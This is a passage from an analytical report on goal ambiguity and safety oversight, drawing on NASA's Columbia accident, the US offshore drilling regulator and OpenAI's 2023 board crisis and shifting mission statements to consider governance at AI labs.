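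Critics would consider the fourth aim a drawback. After the E. coli outbreak, Jack in the Box blamed a supplier and stressed that it had followed federal safety standards, though state requirements were stricter. Selivanovskikh and colleagues list weak enforcement and little media scrutiny among the conditions that make this kind of ambiguity effective, so it works best when outsiders can't easily check what the organisation did.

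In the review, ambiguity counts as useful if it served the organisation. One of the 22 studies covers the Sicilian Mafia, which used contradictory statements to avoid outside scrutiny. By this standard the tactic worked for a long time, even though it protected a criminal organisation. A vague mission could likewise help an AI lab attract staff, reassure investors and avoid lawsuits while doing nothing for the public.

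The reviewers found later costs for all four aims, including mistrust and indecision. For collaboration, they suggest that ambiguity helps most early in a project, and that strong outside pressure to perform and an uncertain environment make it less useful. AI labs face plenty of both pressure and uncertainty. These patterns are tentative because most of the research is qualitative case studies. The reviewers call for experiments, which could test whether the ambiguity caused the benefits, and acknowledge that their coding was subjective.

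Which documents are vague may matter as much as how vague they are. *The Burden of Ambiguity* (2018), a study of writing at a cooperative, found that vague job descriptions left key positions dysfunctional and led to a crisis, which fits the earlier evidence on role ambiguity. But vague bylaws let members reinterpret the cooperative's goals and make the changes it needed to become solvent. Because the members reinterpreted the goals when they needed money, the change could count as adaptation or as drift.

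Research on public employees is also mixed. In *A conceptual framework for analysis of goal ambiguity in public organizations*, Rainey and Jung (2015) collected earlier claims about the good and bad effects of goal ambiguity and turned them into testable propositions. In *Developing and Testing a New Goal Taxonomy*, Davis and Stazyk (2015) argued that the effects on employees depend on how ambiguous the goals are and how much political support the organisation has.

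In a later study, Stazyk and Davis found that leadership matters as well. Employees who saw their leaders as "transformational" (roughly, able to inspire people to work for a larger purpose) thought clear goals helped them apply public values in decisions, while those who didn't thought clear goals got in the way. The study covered the values of efficiency, effectiveness and economy, so it can't show whether clear goals also help or hinder fairness or safety.

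### The case against precise goals

Precise goals can also cause harm. In *Goals Gone Wild*, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) accept that specific, challenging goals usually improve performance on the assigned task, but they argue that managers and researchers have ignored the side effects.

The best-known example in *Goals Gone Wild* is the Ford Pinto. In the late 1960s Ford was losing customers to foreign makers of small cars, and it set out to build one that weighed under 2,000 pounds, cost under $2,000 and was ready for sale in 1970. According to the paper, managers approved safety checks that nobody had performed. Engineers had placed the fuel tank behind the rear axle with less than 10 inches of crush space, and the car could catch fire in a collision. The paper reports that Ford's executives later discovered the danger but calculated that lawsuits would cost less than a repair.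 It attributes 53 deaths to the fires.

Ford had exact targets for weight, price and date, and on this account no comparable target for safety. The harm may therefore have come from the imbalance between the goals more than from precision itself. Two experiments that Ordóñez and colleagues cite show how this can happen:

- Barry Staw and Richard Boettger asked students to proofread a paragraph for a college brochure that contained errors of both grammar and content. Students told to "do your best" were more likely to correct both kinds than students told to correct only one.
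- Stephen Gilliland and Ronald Landis gave people goals for both the quantity and the quality of their work in choosing stocks. When both goals were difficult, people sacrificed quality to reach the quantity goal.

The second experiment is closer to an AI lab's situation, where revenue is easier to measure than safety. Telling staff to pursue both may not be enough.

Precise goals can also tempt people to cheat or take risks. In an experiment by Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Bambi Douma, people with a specific, challenging goal were more likely to overstate their results, especially when they had narrowly missed it. In other experiments, such goals led people to choose riskier gambles. The retailer Sears set its car repair staff a target of $147 in sales per hour, and they responded by overcharging customers and doing unnecessary repairs.

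Even a sensible target, if it is precise, can lead people to stop once they reach it. A study of New York taxi drivers found that many aimed for a fixed daily income, reached it sooner on rainy days and went home when passengers most needed them. A lab's safety team could similarly stop looking for dangers once a model has passed the required tests.

Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, the psychologists most associated with goal-setting research, replied to their critics in *Has goal setting gone wild, or have its attackers abandoned good scholarship?* (2009), accusing them of "treating anecdotes as evidence". They responded to the cheating experiment with "fair enough, but is this a typical finding?" They also pointed out that they had been among the first to warn managers about the dangers of goals.

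Ordóñez and her co-authors answered in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009). They agreed that the cheating result was not typical, but explained that most experiments on goals give people no opportunity to cheat and so couldn't have found it. They compared the result to early reports of heart attacks among people taking the painkiller Vioxx, which didn't prove that the drug was dangerous but were a good reason to investigate.

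Hundreds of experiments support Locke and Latham's claim that specific, challenging goals raise performance, but many used simple tasks with an obvious measure of success, such as solving anagrams. We can infer little from them about a decision whose most important outcome is hard to measure. The experiments on side effects show that precise goals can cause neglect, risk-taking and cheating, but not how often this happens in real companies. The corporate disasters are weaker evidence still, because they were chosen for ending badly and nobody counted the companies that set equally precise goals and did fine.

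This evidence does not show that Ford would have built a safer car with a vaguer goal. "Build a good small car" would have left managers under the same pressure from competitors, with safety still undefined. Ordóñez and colleagues advise managers to set goals that cover quality as well as quantity. For Ford, that would have meant adding a safety goal. They also warn that people with several goals tend to concentrate on one, so somebody would have needed the authority to enforce the safety goal. For complex and changing work, they suggest learning goals instead of performance goals. A lab might ask its testers to find out how a model could help an attacker instead of to finish a fixed list of tests by Friday.

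### When vagueness helped

The studies suggest five conditions under which a vague goal is more likely to help than harm. These conditions rest mostly on single cases, and applying them to AI labs takes some judgement.

- People agreed on a specific meaning before they had to act together. BizEd's staff cooperated once they treated accreditation as the shared priority. At a lab, this would mean agreeing before a launch decision what the mission requires of that launch.
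- Cooperation didn't cost anyone much permanently. The academics at BizEd went back to their research after the visit. Safety staff who agree to release a model may not be able to reverse the decision, especially if the lab lets anyone download it.
- Leaders replaced the vagueness with clearer guidance in time. The hospital merger and GenCo both ran into trouble when they didn't. A lab that leaves a key term undefined through several launches fails this condition.
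- People knew their own jobs and powers even though the larger purpose was open. The cooperative benefited from vague bylaws but suffered from vague job descriptions. At a lab, staff should know who can stop a launch.
- An outsider could reject the organisation's interpretation. The agency could have refused BizEd accreditation again, whereas Jack in the Box initially chose for itself which safety standards to talk about. At a lab, this calls for a veto held by somebody who doesn't profit from the launch.

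## NASA and the offshore drilling regulator: safety among competing goals

NASA was working towards an exact date on a shrinking budget before it lost the space shuttle Columbia, much as Ford had been with the Pinto. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank 81.9 seconds after liftoff and hit the left wing. The damaged wing failed when the shuttle returned to Earth on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. Unlike Ford, NASA had a written safety requirement covering the fault. Its design rules required a tank that shed no debris, but debris had struck the shuttle on every flight, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003).

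### How the launch date came first

NASA's leaders stressed safety while cutting the shuttle program's resources. The program's budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, and its workforce fell from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002. The International Space Station was late and over budget, and the White House made NASA cover the overruns from the part of its budget that also paid for the shuttle.

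In 2001 managers planned to launch a key section of the station on 19 February 2004. The date was realistic at the time, and they assumed they could move it if necessary. But NASA feared that the station would lose its political support if the launch was late, so managers kept the date as delays accumulated. By late summer 2002 they needed to fly ten missions in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent them a screen saver that counted down to the launch. They cut back some tests and inspections to save days, although by December they expected to be one or two months late anyway.

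In October 2002 foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster rocket on another flight. NASA had classified every earlier known loss from that spot as an "in-flight anomaly", but this time managers chose a less serious category and postponed the deadline for finding a fix until after Columbia's launch. Senior managers later denied that the 2004 date had put undue pressure on anyone. Their staff disagreed. The board believed the staff, but claimed only that the date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the foam.

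NASA sometimes put safety ahead of its schedule. In summer 2002 it grounded the whole fleet over technical problems other than foam, which used up much of the spare time in the schedule. It would delay a launch for a danger it considered serious, but it had gradually stopped seeing foam that way, because each safe landing made the damage look more tolerable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this "normalization of deviance".

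This was drift rather than adaptation, because NASA relaxed its view of the foam without ever testing what a large piece would do to the front edge of a wing. The requirement was clear, so a more precise one would not have helped. NASA had leeway in deciding whether a breach mattered. Counting NASA's goals, the method Chun and Rainey used to measure priority ambiguity, would have missed that leeway.

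### Who had to prove what

Engineers saw the foam strike on film the day after Columbia's launch. It was larger than any they had seen before, and they made three separate requests for the Defense Department to photograph the wing in orbit. Managers wanted to know who had a "mandatory" need for the pictures, but never explained how to demonstrate one. The engineers therefore had to show that the wing was dangerously damaged without the pictures that could have shown it. They relied instead on a computer model, although the foam was 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. The board concluded that an organisation doing dangerous work should have to show that an operation is safe, and that NASA had "inverted this burden of proof".

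NASA had made the same mistake before the shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986. Engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching in unusually cold weather, but lacked the data to prove the cold was dangerous. Their managers overruled them after NASA objected to the delay.

The burden of proof determines which goal comes first, even if nobody has ranked them, and it matters most when evidence is thin. Suppose engineers can say only that the chance of fatal damage is between 1% and 30%. With the same facts and the same official goals, the mission continues as planned if engineers must prove danger, but managers have to get the photographs and prepare for the worst if they must prove safety.

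The photographs might have saved the crew. NASA later studied whether another shuttle, Atlantis, could have reached Columbia before the crew's supplies ran out, and judged a rescue "challenging but feasible" if managers had known about the damage within the first week. The rescue would have required flawless preparations and exposed a second crew to the same risk from foam.

### Safety staff without the power to stop a launch

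NASA told the board that any employee could halt an operation at the first hint of a problem, but its safety representatives sat through the important meetings about the foam and raised no objections. The shuttle programme paid for the safety staff who oversaw it, and it decided how much of their work to buy. One safety manager represented the programme, a space centre and headquarters at the same time, and was supposed to independently assess their own work.

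The commission that investigated Challenger had recommended an independent safety office with direct authority across NASA. NASA created the office but didn't give it that authority. In 2002 a task force suggested that an independent safety body should hold one of "three keys" needed for each launch, with NASA and its main contractor holding the others. The Columbia board thought this imperfect but agreed that an independent body should be able to stop a launch. Three of its recommendations dealt with how NASA was organised:

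- An independent engineering authority should set the technical requirements, decide what counts as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle is ready. Headquarters should fund it, and it should have no responsibility for cost or schedule.
- The safety office at headquarters should have its own budget and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.
- The office responsible for making the shuttle's parts work together should cover the whole vehicle, including the orbiter (the part that carries the crew), which another office had handled.

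Only the new engineering authority would be able to grant waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a requirement. This power matters because whoever grants exceptions to a rule largely determines what it means in practice. NASA had listed 4,222 components whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

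The board criticised NASA for separating safety engineering from mainstream engineering, which left safety engineers with little influence on the shuttle's design. It preferred the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, where the engineers who set technical requirements are also responsible for safety, while other people manage cost and schedule. That programme had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. This doesn't prove that the structure prevented accidents, because the Navy's programmes also had stronger safety training, and its submarine safety programme was better protected from budget cuts. The board warned that reorganising can increase the risk of error at first.

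### A regulator that also collected the money

The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's revenue from them and regulated their safety. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people. About 4.9 million barrels of oil then leaked into the Gulf of Mexico, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011).

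Critics argued that an agency responsible for bringing in oil money had a reason to be lenient with the companies that paid it. There was plenty of evidence that it was lax. The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service's dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010) reported that a consultant had warned six years earlier that the device meant to stop blowouts might not work in deep water, and the agency had required no changes. Its employees had also accepted gifts from companies they regulated. But these facts don't show that collecting revenue made the agency lax, because its staff may instead have been too close to the industry or have been doing what politicians wanted. The blog post *Why Agencies Fail* argues that the agency sped up drilling permits because members of Congress from the Gulf region expected it to.

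About a month after the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that the agency's "three distinct and conflicting missions" had to be divided. He chose this remedy while the well was still leaking, before investigators could establish the cause. A separate revenue office opened in October 2010, and separate bureaus for leasing and safety followed a year later.

The political scientist Christopher Carrigan tested the belief behind the split in *Structured to Fail?* (2012). He compared federal agencies using the White House budget office's PART grades and found that regulators with other major jobs performed worse. The weaknesses of those grades affect his result. It also doesn't show that splitting such agencies would help, since politicians may combine jobs because they are closely connected and hard to do separately.

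Carrigan then studied the drilling regulator itself, including its staffing, budgets and appearances before Congress from the early 1980s to 2009. The revenue staff worked mainly from Colorado and most of the offshore staff around the Gulf, so the agency had already partly separated the two jobs. Carrigan argues that an agency's structure can shape its priorities, but so can the preferences of politicians and the public. If the pressure to drill came from outside, dividing the agency would not have removed it.

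Later events give this argument some support. In July 2026 the Interior Department recombined the leasing and safety bureaus as the Marine Minerals Administration, as Stevenson (2026) reported in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*. A few weeks later the department proposed easing safety requirements for Arctic drilling. This looks like what critics of the merger feared, but it was the Trump administration's second attempt, as Anchondo (2026) notes in *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*, and the first came while the bureaus were still separate.

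### When splitting the missions makes things worse

Carrigan also built a formal model of the choice between one agency and two, and developed it further in *Clarity or collaboration* (2017). It takes the point of view of a politician who wants two goals met:

1. The politician assigns a value to the success or failure of each goal.
2. The model gives the probability of each combination of success and failure. Putting both goals in one agency makes its priorities less clear, which lowers the chance of success. Dividing them makes it harder to coordinate tasks that depend on each other, which can also lower it.
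3. The politician works out the expected value of one agency and of two, and chooses the higher.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that meeting the revenue goal is worth 40 and meeting the safety goal is worth 60. An agency with clear priorities and perfect coordination would meet each goal 80% of the time. Unclear priorities reduce that probability by *a* in a combined agency, and poor coordination reduces it by *k* in divided ones:

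Value of one agency = 100 × (0.8 − *a*)

Value of two agencies = 100 × (0.8 − *k*)

If *a* is 0.10 and *k* is 0.15, one agency is worth 70 and two are worth 65, so the politician should combine them even though unclear priorities do harm. If *a* rises to 0.20 and *k* stays the same, the combined agency is worth only 60 and two are still worth 65, so splitting is better. But Carrigan finds that coordination matters more when ambiguity does more damage. If whatever raised *a* to 0.20 also raised *k* to 0.25, two agencies would be worth 55, compared with 60 for one, and combining them would again be better.

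Carrigan's model also implies that uncertainty about priorities can help when an agency has misunderstood what politicians want. Suppose Congress wants 60 of an agency's 100 staff to work on safety, but the agency wrongly believes Congress cares more about revenue, so it would assign only 20. If the agency were unsure of Congress's priorities, it might assign 50, which is closer to 60.

The model derives results from its assumptions and does not measure how large *a* and *k* were at the drilling regulator. The structure with the highest total value may also be worse for safety. Suppose unclear priorities harm only the safety goal, perhaps because revenue is easier to measure. With *a* at 0.20 for safety and zero for revenue, the combined agency is worth 40 × 0.8 + 60 × 0.6 = 68. Splitting the agency with *k* at 0.15 is worth only 65, but it gives a 65% chance of meeting the safety goal, compared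 with 60% for the combined agency. Someone who cares mainly about preventing disasters should therefore look at the safety figure separately.

### What outsiders can check at an AI lab

It is easiest to see where a lab places the burden of proof when it makes decisions with incomplete evidence. After an unclear safety test, for example, it might delay the model until it knows more, or release it because nobody has shown it is dangerous. It also matters who controls further testing. Safety staff who need an executive's permission to run another test are in a similar position to the engineers who wanted photographs of Columbia. A lab can't prove that a general-purpose model is completely safe, so it needs to decide before testing how much evidence is enough. Otherwise managers can lower the standard when a launch is near.

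Written authority to stop a launch is weak evidence that anyone will use it, as NASA's assurances showed. Past use is better evidence, so the two delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested are informative. Outsiders should also ask who pays and promotes the safety staff, who can overrule them, and who decides whether a worrying result breaches the lab's rules. If the executive responsible for the launch date decides what counts as a breach, the lab could release almost anything even under a strict rule.

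Separating safety from production can help or hurt, depending on which parts of the work are separated. People who test a model need to know how it was trained, and those who build it need to hear quickly what the tests found, so moving all safety work to a distant department could make that work worse. The shuttle evidence supports keeping testers close to builders while giving control of safety standards, exceptions and the final veto to people who don't answer for revenue or the launch date. A lab could check whether this works by recording how often problems surface late because the two groups didn't share information, since frequent cases would suggest too much separation. It could also record how often managers override safety objections. Frequent overrides would suggest that the people responsible for safety have too little independence.

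## OpenAI's board and the dismissal of Sam Altman, November 2023

On paper, OpenAI's board in 2023 had the power that NASA's safety staff lacked. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled several for-profit subsidiaries. The nonprofit's directors owed their legal duties to its mission, most of them held no shares in the business, and they could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. They dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Four days later they agreed to take him back, and most of them gave up their seats.

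### From Friday to Tuesday

Four directors decided to dismiss Altman: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founder; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre. In Friday's announcement, OpenAI (2023) said they did so because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the board to do its job. The directors also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as board chairman, and he resigned from the company. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

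Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no warning of the dismissal. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that a director should have called first and described the affair as "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. By Saturday, Nadella had Microsoft's lawyers preparing papers for a new company that could employ OpenAI's staff, California Insider reported, citing documents shown in court.

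Over the weekend the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch. On Monday Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft. The same day, OpenAI's staff sent the board a letter threatening to follow Altman unless every director resigned and the board appointed two new independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor". Microsoft had promised them all jobs. By the end of the day 747 of the 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

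On Tuesday the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. D'Angelo stayed on, while Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chairman, and the economist Larry Summers took another seat. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024 with three new directors, who had held senior posts at the Gates Foundation, Sony and the grocery delivery company Instacart.

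### Could the end of OpenAI serve its mission?

In its announcement, the board said that OpenAI "was deliberately structured to advance our mission" and that the directors remained committed to that mission. In their letter, staff accused the same directors of lacking "care for our mission". They also recalled that executives had advised the board to resign because this would "best serve our mission", as quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. Vinod Khosla, an early investor, wrote that the directors had misapplied effective altruism, a movement to which Toner had ties, and could have delayed the benefits of AI for the whole world.

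The sharpest disagreement was over whether the mission required OpenAI to survive. According to the letter, reproduced in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, the board told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission." Sutskever described the exchange in an October 2025 deposition. He said the executives had told the board that OpenAI would collapse without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent, and he recalled her putting it even more directly than that.

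*One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) relays Toner's account of a company lawyer who warned that directors might breach their legal duties if they stayed and OpenAI fell apart. Toner considered the warning an intimidation tactic and answered that even the company's destruction might fit OpenAI's mission.

OpenAI's mission is defined by an outcome and doesn't require the company to build AGI itself. Under its charter, OpenAI would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve that outcome. If the directors thought a chief executive they couldn't trust would make AGI more dangerous, they could reasonably prefer no OpenAI to one led by Altman.

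Sutskever confirmed at trial that the remaining directors had also met Anthropic about a proposal for the rival lab to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). In the deposition he recalled that the talks were very brief and ended because of practical obstacles Anthropic raised. Directors who cared only about controlling OpenAI are unlikely to have discussed giving that control to a competitor.

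The staff's opposite reading was also reasonable. OpenAI couldn't ensure anything if it no longer existed, and the research scientist Noam Brown warned that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern". Most of the same people would probably have continued the work at Microsoft, under Altman and without a nonprofit board above them. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed the letter for this reason, because she expected Microsoft to be even less devoted to AI safety.

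Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying the company would serve the mission, but his answer that weekend was "definitely 'No'". He and Toner disagreed on this even though they had voted together and shared the same doubts about Altman. A more precise statement of values might not have resolved their disagreement, because much of it depended on forecasts of what would happen to the staff and the technology if OpenAI collapsed.

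### What the directors say about honesty and safety

Press reports at the time suggested that the board thought Altman was underestimating the dangers of AI. Shear, the interim chief executive, denied this within days. Toner also denied it after leaving the board, saying "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". She wrote that the decision was about whether the board could supervise the company.

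Toner gave examples on a podcast in May 2024. She said the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. By her account, Altman hadn't told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, even though he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company, and he had given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes. Two executives had told the board that they didn't think Altman was the right person to lead the company to AGI, according to ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup*.

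More detail came out in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. (The jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission.) *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that the nonprofit structure could resist investors only if the company's leaders kept the board informed, and that the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them.

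Two of the incidents concerned safety reviews. OpenAI had an internal deployment safety board that evaluated risky releases before launch. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists the deployment of GPT-4 in India before the safety board's review among the warning signs that led to the dismissal. The other incident involved a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. According to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*, Murati testified that Altman had not been truthful about whether a new model needed the safety board's review.

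For at least a year, Sutskever had thought about removing Altman. The independent directors asked him for a memo, and he wrote one of 52 pages in which he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. At trial he called this conduct "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI.

The memo is weaker evidence than its length suggests. Sutskever said in the deposition that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, and that he hadn't checked her accounts with several of the other people involved. He didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The memo and Murati's testimony are therefore not independent sources, though Toner and McCauley had firsthand knowledge of what Altman told the board.

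Altman denies the charge. According to a second report by California Insider, he testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and attributed the conflict to misunderstandings.

### What the law firm concluded

In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, they reached four main conclusions:

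- The board's announcement had accurately stated its reasons.
- The dismissal resulted from a loss of trust in Altman. It did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances.
- The board had acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond.
- The board was within its broad discretion to dismiss Altman, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

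The last conclusion means that the board was allowed either to dismiss Altman or to keep him, though it is easy to misread as clearing him. The summary doesn't describe the incidents behind the loss of trust, so readers can't judge how serious they were. The new directors who commissioned the review had joined the board as part of the agreement that brought Altman back, so they had some reason to welcome a result that would settle the dispute.

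The review's statement about product safety and the testimony about skipped safety reviews seem to conflict, but they could both be true if the directors were worried about being unable to find out whether anyone had checked GPT-4 Turbo, rather than about the model being dangerous. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, made a similar point as an expert witness for Musk. He assumed that Altman had released the model without a review and misled colleagues about the need for one, and said the board could not accept this even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side paid Schizer $1,500 an hour and had to prove the assumption he relied on.

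### What decided the outcome

Distrust of Altman best explains why the board dismissed him. The directors gave this reason on the day, Toner repeated it three weeks later, WilmerHale confirmed it, and the 2026 testimony is consistent with it. The mission may also have motivated them, since their job was to make sure that OpenAI served it, and they couldn't do that if the chief executive misinformed them. The talks with Anthropic also suggest that at least some directors were willing to give up the company for the mission.

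Nothing in the record suggests that the directors changed their minds about Altman's honesty between Friday and Tuesday, so distrust doesn't explain why they took him back. In 2026 Sutskever still stood by the decision to dismiss Altman, though he faulted the rushed process and the legal advice, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. He testified that he reversed course because "had I not done this, the company would be destroyed", as CTech reported. Murati also supported Altman's return because she thought the company might fall apart. The 747 signatures therefore don't show that everyone who signed had confidence in Altman.

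The staff could make this threat because Microsoft had offered them all jobs. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI had guarded against the wrong people. Its structure kept ordinary shareholders weak, but the company gave large stakes in future profits to its staff and Microsoft, "superstakeholders" it couldn't operate without. Microsoft also had some influence over what happened next. Nadella and Altman exchanged texts about possible new directors, and Nadella described the texts in court as suggestions.

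Money probably mattered to some of the signatories, but it is hard to say how much, because employees who feared for their shares, their colleagues or the mission all had reason to sign. Sutskever said in his deposition that he hadn't been worried about losing his shares that weekend, though his stake was worth about $7 billion by May 2026.

OpenAI's documents had been unusually clear about money. On its website, OpenAI advised investors to treat their investment "in the spirit of a donation", and the partnership agreement of one subsidiary gave the nonprofit's purposes priority over profit. Investors still pressed for Altman's return. Their pressure despite these terms is the best evidence that clearer wording in the mission would not have saved the board's decision. Even if the mission had included a sentence saying that it mattered more than OpenAI's survival, staff could still have resigned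 and Microsoft could still have hired them.

The board's own mistakes added to this leverage. Nadella couldn't get a clear explanation from the directors. Toner says employees heard of only two possible outcomes, Altman's return or the end of the company. Sutskever hadn't expected the staff to feel strongly either way. If the directors had investigated first, shown staff some of their evidence and found a successor willing to stay, fewer people might have signed, though nobody can say whether that would have changed the result.

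The vagueness of the mission played a smaller part. It didn't start the conflict, and OpenAI's directors had the authority to settle disputes about what the mission meant, but the staff refused to accept their decision. Matland's model predicts that the strongest local coalition will get its way when a policy is ambiguous and conflict is sharp, as happened here. Vagueness may also have helped build the staff coalition, by letting OpenAI recruit people who assumed that its mission and its success were the same thing.

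### Authority over the mission without control of staff or money

The argument over OpenAI's survival is a clear case of mission comprehension ambiguity. The directors had the legal authority to choose between the two readings, but they needed employees to carry out the choice and Microsoft to keep paying for computing power. When both refused, the directors' reading had no effect. Most of the people entitled to interpret the mission were replaced after the crisis, though its wording stayed the same. Campbell worried that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones. In 2024 OpenAI dissolved two teams that worked on the long-term risks of AI, including hers, but no evidence connects this to the change of directors.

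Directive ambiguity caused problems before the board had decided anything. The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo was about whether a review requirement applied to that model. Sutskever's memo accused Altman of misreporting to Murati what another executive, Jason Kwon, thought about the need for a review. With a written list of the releases that required one, Murati could have checked for herself. Rules about what the chief executive had to report, and when, would also have given the directors something more specific than a "pattern of behavior" to show the staff.

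Better rules of this kind would have helped the board more than a clearer mission, and they don't require one. A director who can point to a launch that skipped a compulsory review has a better chance of persuading employees than one who says the chief executive wasn't candid. In March 2024, the new board strengthened the conflict-of-interest policy, created a committee for mission and strategy, and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline, which gives directors information that doesn't pass through the chief executive. These changes didn't reduce OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's money or make it harder for staff to leave.

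## OpenAI's changing mission and charter, 2015 to 2026

By November 2023, when people fought over OpenAI's mission, the company had already changed the mission's wording several times. OpenAI was founded in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab that would benefit society by making its findings public and royalty-free, as the management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim recounts in an article carried by Claims Journal. As a nonprofit, it had to describe its mission each year on a public tax form. Willison (2026) notes in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that this description has legal weight because the tax authority can use it to judge whether a nonprofit still deserves its tax exemption.

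### Nine years of tax forms

Gioino (2026) compared the forms for 2016 to 2024 in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. The table gives the main changes.

| Tax year | What OpenAI would do | Safety | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | "advance digital intelligence" to benefit humanity, and openly share its plans | Help the world "build safe AI technology" | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
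| 2018–2020 | The same, without the openness | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 2021 | "build general-purpose artificial intelligence that benefits humanity" | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | Unchanged |
| 2022–2023 | Build AI that "safely benefits humanity" | As in 2021, with "safely" added to the mission | Unchanged |
| 2024 | "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | Nothing | Nothing |

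OpenAI's *Form 990 (2024)* (2025) was the first without any reference to safety, as all the earlier forms mentioned safe AI technology. Gioino writes that every earlier form contained the word "safely", but of the forms quoted in the article, only those for 2022 and 2023 do. Altman signed the 2024 form on 17 November 2025, a few weeks after the company restructured.

OpenAI had used the sentence on that form seven years earlier in its charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, but gave the tax authority a different description until 2023. Gioino quotes OpenAI's explanation that the words and approach changed "to serve the same goal".

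OpenAI's tax forms often lagged behind what it was doing, and they reflected its need to make money about six years late. In 2023 it still called itself "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", four years after it had created a for-profit subsidiary and promised Microsoft a share of future profits. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license its technology because building a product "would mean changing our focus" (quoted in Willison, 2026), but it launched ChatGPT three years later.

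### The promise to help a competitor

In its charter, OpenAI called its duty to humanity its "primary fiduciary duty". It also promised, at the risk of losing its business, to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for safety precautions. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Brockman as saying, in a similar description of the mission, that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

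OpenAI also wrote in the charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. It committed itself both to leading and to giving way, so exactly when it must switch matters a great deal.

OpenAI didn't specify whose values it meant by "value-aligned" or how far another lab's values could differ. Anthropic has a good claim to be "safety-conscious". Its founders left OpenAI promising to prioritise safety, and in early 2022 it held back its first version of Claude to do safety research, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*. But the two companies disagree about who should control AI. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Trump administration unrestricted military access to its models, and OpenAI then signed its own deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI could argue that a lab that sets such limits keeps too much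 power for itself and is therefore not value-aligned, however careful it is.

OpenAI's promise to help applies only if the other project "comes close to building AGI before we do". Whether a project has come close depends on the definition of AGI, which the charter gives as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" could mean most jobs or most of the wages paid, and it isn't clear whether manual work counts. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 shows Anthropic's progress in mathematics, but mathematics is a small part of the economy. If the two labs are level, OpenAI can also say that the commitment doesn't apply, because Anthropic didn't get close first.

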